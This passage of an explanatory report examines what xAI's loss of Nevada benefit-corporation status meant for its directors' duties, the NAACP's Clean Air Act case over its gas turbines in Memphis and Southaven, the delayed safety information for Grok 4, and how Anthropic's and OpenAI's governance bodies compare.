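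| Directors' liability for damages | Requires intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law | Same |

Section 78.138 does not mention the environment, but directors may consider it because the section's list of permitted interests is open-ended. They do not have to treat the effect on any one group as the dominant factor. According to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), a legal practice guide, the section frees boards from having to focus solely on shareholder value when they weigh a transaction. An xAI director who wanted to serve the public therefore lost little freedom to do so when the status ended.

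When xAI gave up the status, its directors lost one argument for spending money on public benefit. Under section 78B.140, creating public benefit counts as being in a benefit corporation's best interests, so a director who wanted cleaner equipment could have cited that rule to colleagues who thought the expense was bad for the company. In an ordinary corporation, a director has to show how the expense serves the company, though the case can include society's interests.

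The change matters more for directors who would rather not think about the public. An ordinary board can leave the subject off its agenda, but a benefit corporation's board has to include it, and minutes that never mention it could become evidence in a benefit enforcement proceeding. xAI's board minutes are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether its directors discussed the public less after May 2024.

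### The turbines in Memphis

xAI's first large data center, Colossus 1, began operating in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. It stands beside Boxtown, a historically Black community. Within a few months, members of the public discovered that xAI was powering it with 35 gas turbines that had no air permits, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). The NAACP is a civil rights organization that has opposed the turbines. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and irritate the airways, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

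xAI's benefit status had ended by May 9, 2024, so chapter 78B did not apply to the company when the turbines were running. It may have applied to some of the planning, since xAI announced the site in early June and must have chosen it earlier. If xAI had kept the status, its directors would have had to consider the effects on the local environment and on the community around the data center. They could then have approved the turbines anyway, for example because waiting for grid power would have delayed the training of Grok.

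The benefit report for 2024 would probably have been due by April 30, 2025. It would have had to cover the environment and the community in some form, because section 78B.080 requires the third-party standard to assess a company's impact on both.

The chapter would not have required xAI to state the number of turbines, their emissions or whether they had permits. Including those details would have depended on the standard xAI chose and how xAI applied it. xAI could also have left anything it considered proprietary, possibly including the site's generating capacity, out of the copy on its website. The neighbors would have known about the turbines for months by the time the report came out. They would mainly have gained the board's opinion of how well xAI had served the public, which they could have compared with their own evidence.

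The neighbors could not have sued under chapter 78B unless they held enough xAI shares or the company's articles or bylaws authorized them to. A director or a large shareholder could have sued, but mainly over whether the board had considered the neighborhood or published its report. A court might have ordered xAI to do those things, but it probably could not have ordered the company to switch off the turbines.

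Shareholders of a Nevada company, with or without benefit status, can sue directors on its behalf for a knowing violation of law. That could include running a power plant that the directors know needs a permit. A knowing violation would have been hard to prove in xAI's case, because local officials had said that the turbines did not need permits for the first 364 days.

### The NAACP's case under the Clean Air Act

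The neighbors had a much better remedy in the federal Clean Air Act. It requires permits before anyone builds or operates a major source of air pollution. Private citizens and groups can sue violators after giving 60 days' notice, and they don't need to own shares in the company.

CNBC's August 2025 story and later reports differ on when the NAACP sued xAI. The NAACP's letters show that it had only given notice by that August. It sent a first notice about the Memphis turbines on June 17, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that at a news conference that day, Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, denied that the 364-day exemption existed for turbines and said that the 364 days had passed anyway.

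No lawsuit over the Memphis turbines appears to have followed. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines. xAI promised "state-of-the-art emissions control technology" and said the facility would be the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country, according to local television station WREG. The NAACP and another group appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit 6 to 1 on December 15, the Tri-State Defender reported.

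xAI removed the Memphis turbines that had no permits after it received the notice, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, also represents the NAACP, so it has an interest in crediting the notice. The permit application dates from January 2025, five months before the notice, and xAI also gained power from the grid that summer. It may have planned to remove some of the turbines anyway.

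The lawsuit concerns a different site. From August 2025, xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power a second data center called Colossus 2. The NAACP sent a notice about these turbines on February 13, 2026. It sued on April 14, according to *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026). The NAACP alleges that xAI ran 27 turbines without permits. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*, the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the plant the largest industrial source of these gases in the greater Memphis area. Nobody has published measurements of the plant's actual emissions.

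xAI's defense is that the turbines are exempt because they are mobile. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted this in July 2025, on the grounds that each turbine would stay on a trailer and remain at the site for less than 12 months. Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on October 30, 2026. She also rejected xAI's claim that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, and refused to dismiss the case, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

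The federal government has also tried to stop the lawsuit. On October 19, Brown turned down the Justice Department's request to dismiss it. Four days later, the department asked her to declare that the case cannot proceed over the government's objection, citing national security and the military's use of Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). No ruling has been reported, and Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

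If the NAACP wins, the court could order xAI to stop running the turbines without permits and to install pollution controls. The NAACP is also seeking civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. Chapter 78B provides no comparable remedies, and ending xAI's benefit status did not affect the case because the Clean Air Act applies to polluters whatever their corporate form.

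The NAACP's lawyers counted the turbines in Southaven using aerial photographs, thermal images and emails between xAI's consultant and the state regulator, which they got through public records requests. A benefit report might have saved them some of this work, but a report for 2025 would not have been due until the end of April 2026, about two weeks after the NAACP sued.

### Safety information about Grok 4

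xAI released Grok 4, a new version of its AI model, on July 9, 2025. Its model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and how it was tested, gained safety information only on August 20, six weeks later. In the meantime people were using the model without that information.

Losing benefit status cannot by itself explain the delay, because Chapter 78B does not require a company to publish safety tests before or after releasing a product. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider Grok 4's effects on customers and society, but they could have done so without publishing anything. The benefit report for 2025 might have discussed the model's safety, but it would have been due eight months after xAI published the information in the model card.

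The status could have had an indirect effect. A board that must regularly consider society's interests might ask for safety results earlier, and critics could have pointed to the company's legal purpose when those results were missing. There is no evidence that either would have happened at xAI.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI compare

Anthropic and OpenAI run their businesses as Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The board decides how much weight to give each, although a duty to balance these interests sounds firmer than Nevada's duty to consider them.

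In other respects Delaware's form is weaker than the one xAI gave up. Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires a report to shareholders only once every two years. The company does not have to publish the report or use a third-party standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. Giving up the status is also easier in Delaware, which since 2020 has required only the ordinary majority vote for a charter amendment, while Nevada requires two-thirds of every class.

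Anthropic and OpenAI have each added another body with power over the company. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Under Delaware's default rule, that would be enough to approve ending the benefit form. But the board normally has to propose a charter amendment first, and the trust's appointees could refuse to do so. Changing the structure also requires several parties to agree.

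Anthropic's trust has weaknesses too. The company's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that gives the board the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

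At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI confirmed this power in a memorandum with California's attorney general. The memorandum also lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. California's attorney general was involved in this arrangement, whereas Nevada's chapter 78B gives no public official a role in enforcement.

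The foundation is less independent than this suggests, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Under OpenAI's own safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether it is safe enough to release. If the committee disagreed, it would have to use its separate power to halt the release.

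No public document shows that xAI ever had a comparable trust or foundation, and by January 2026 it had only one director.

Even these extra bodies may not change how a company behaves. Lévesque's November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI and the public interest, compared the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. It found that structures meant to balance profit with wider responsibilities fail to do so under financial pressure. This supports Barzuza's view that xAI's status was worth little. But three companies are a small sample, and they differ in much more than their legal form.

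xAI is not one of the three companies, so applying the findings to it is an inference. Its own history can't fill the gap. A comparison of its conduct before and after May 2024 would show little, because its first large data center and most of its products came after the status had ended.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. But in *Coming Soon* (2026), an announcement of the study, Lévesque points out that a listing gives shareholders new ways to press a company and brings stricter disclosure duties under securities law. Those duties now apply to xAI's owner, SpaceX, because it has sold shares to the public. They mainly protect investors, however, and do not require SpaceX to assess whether xAI benefits society.
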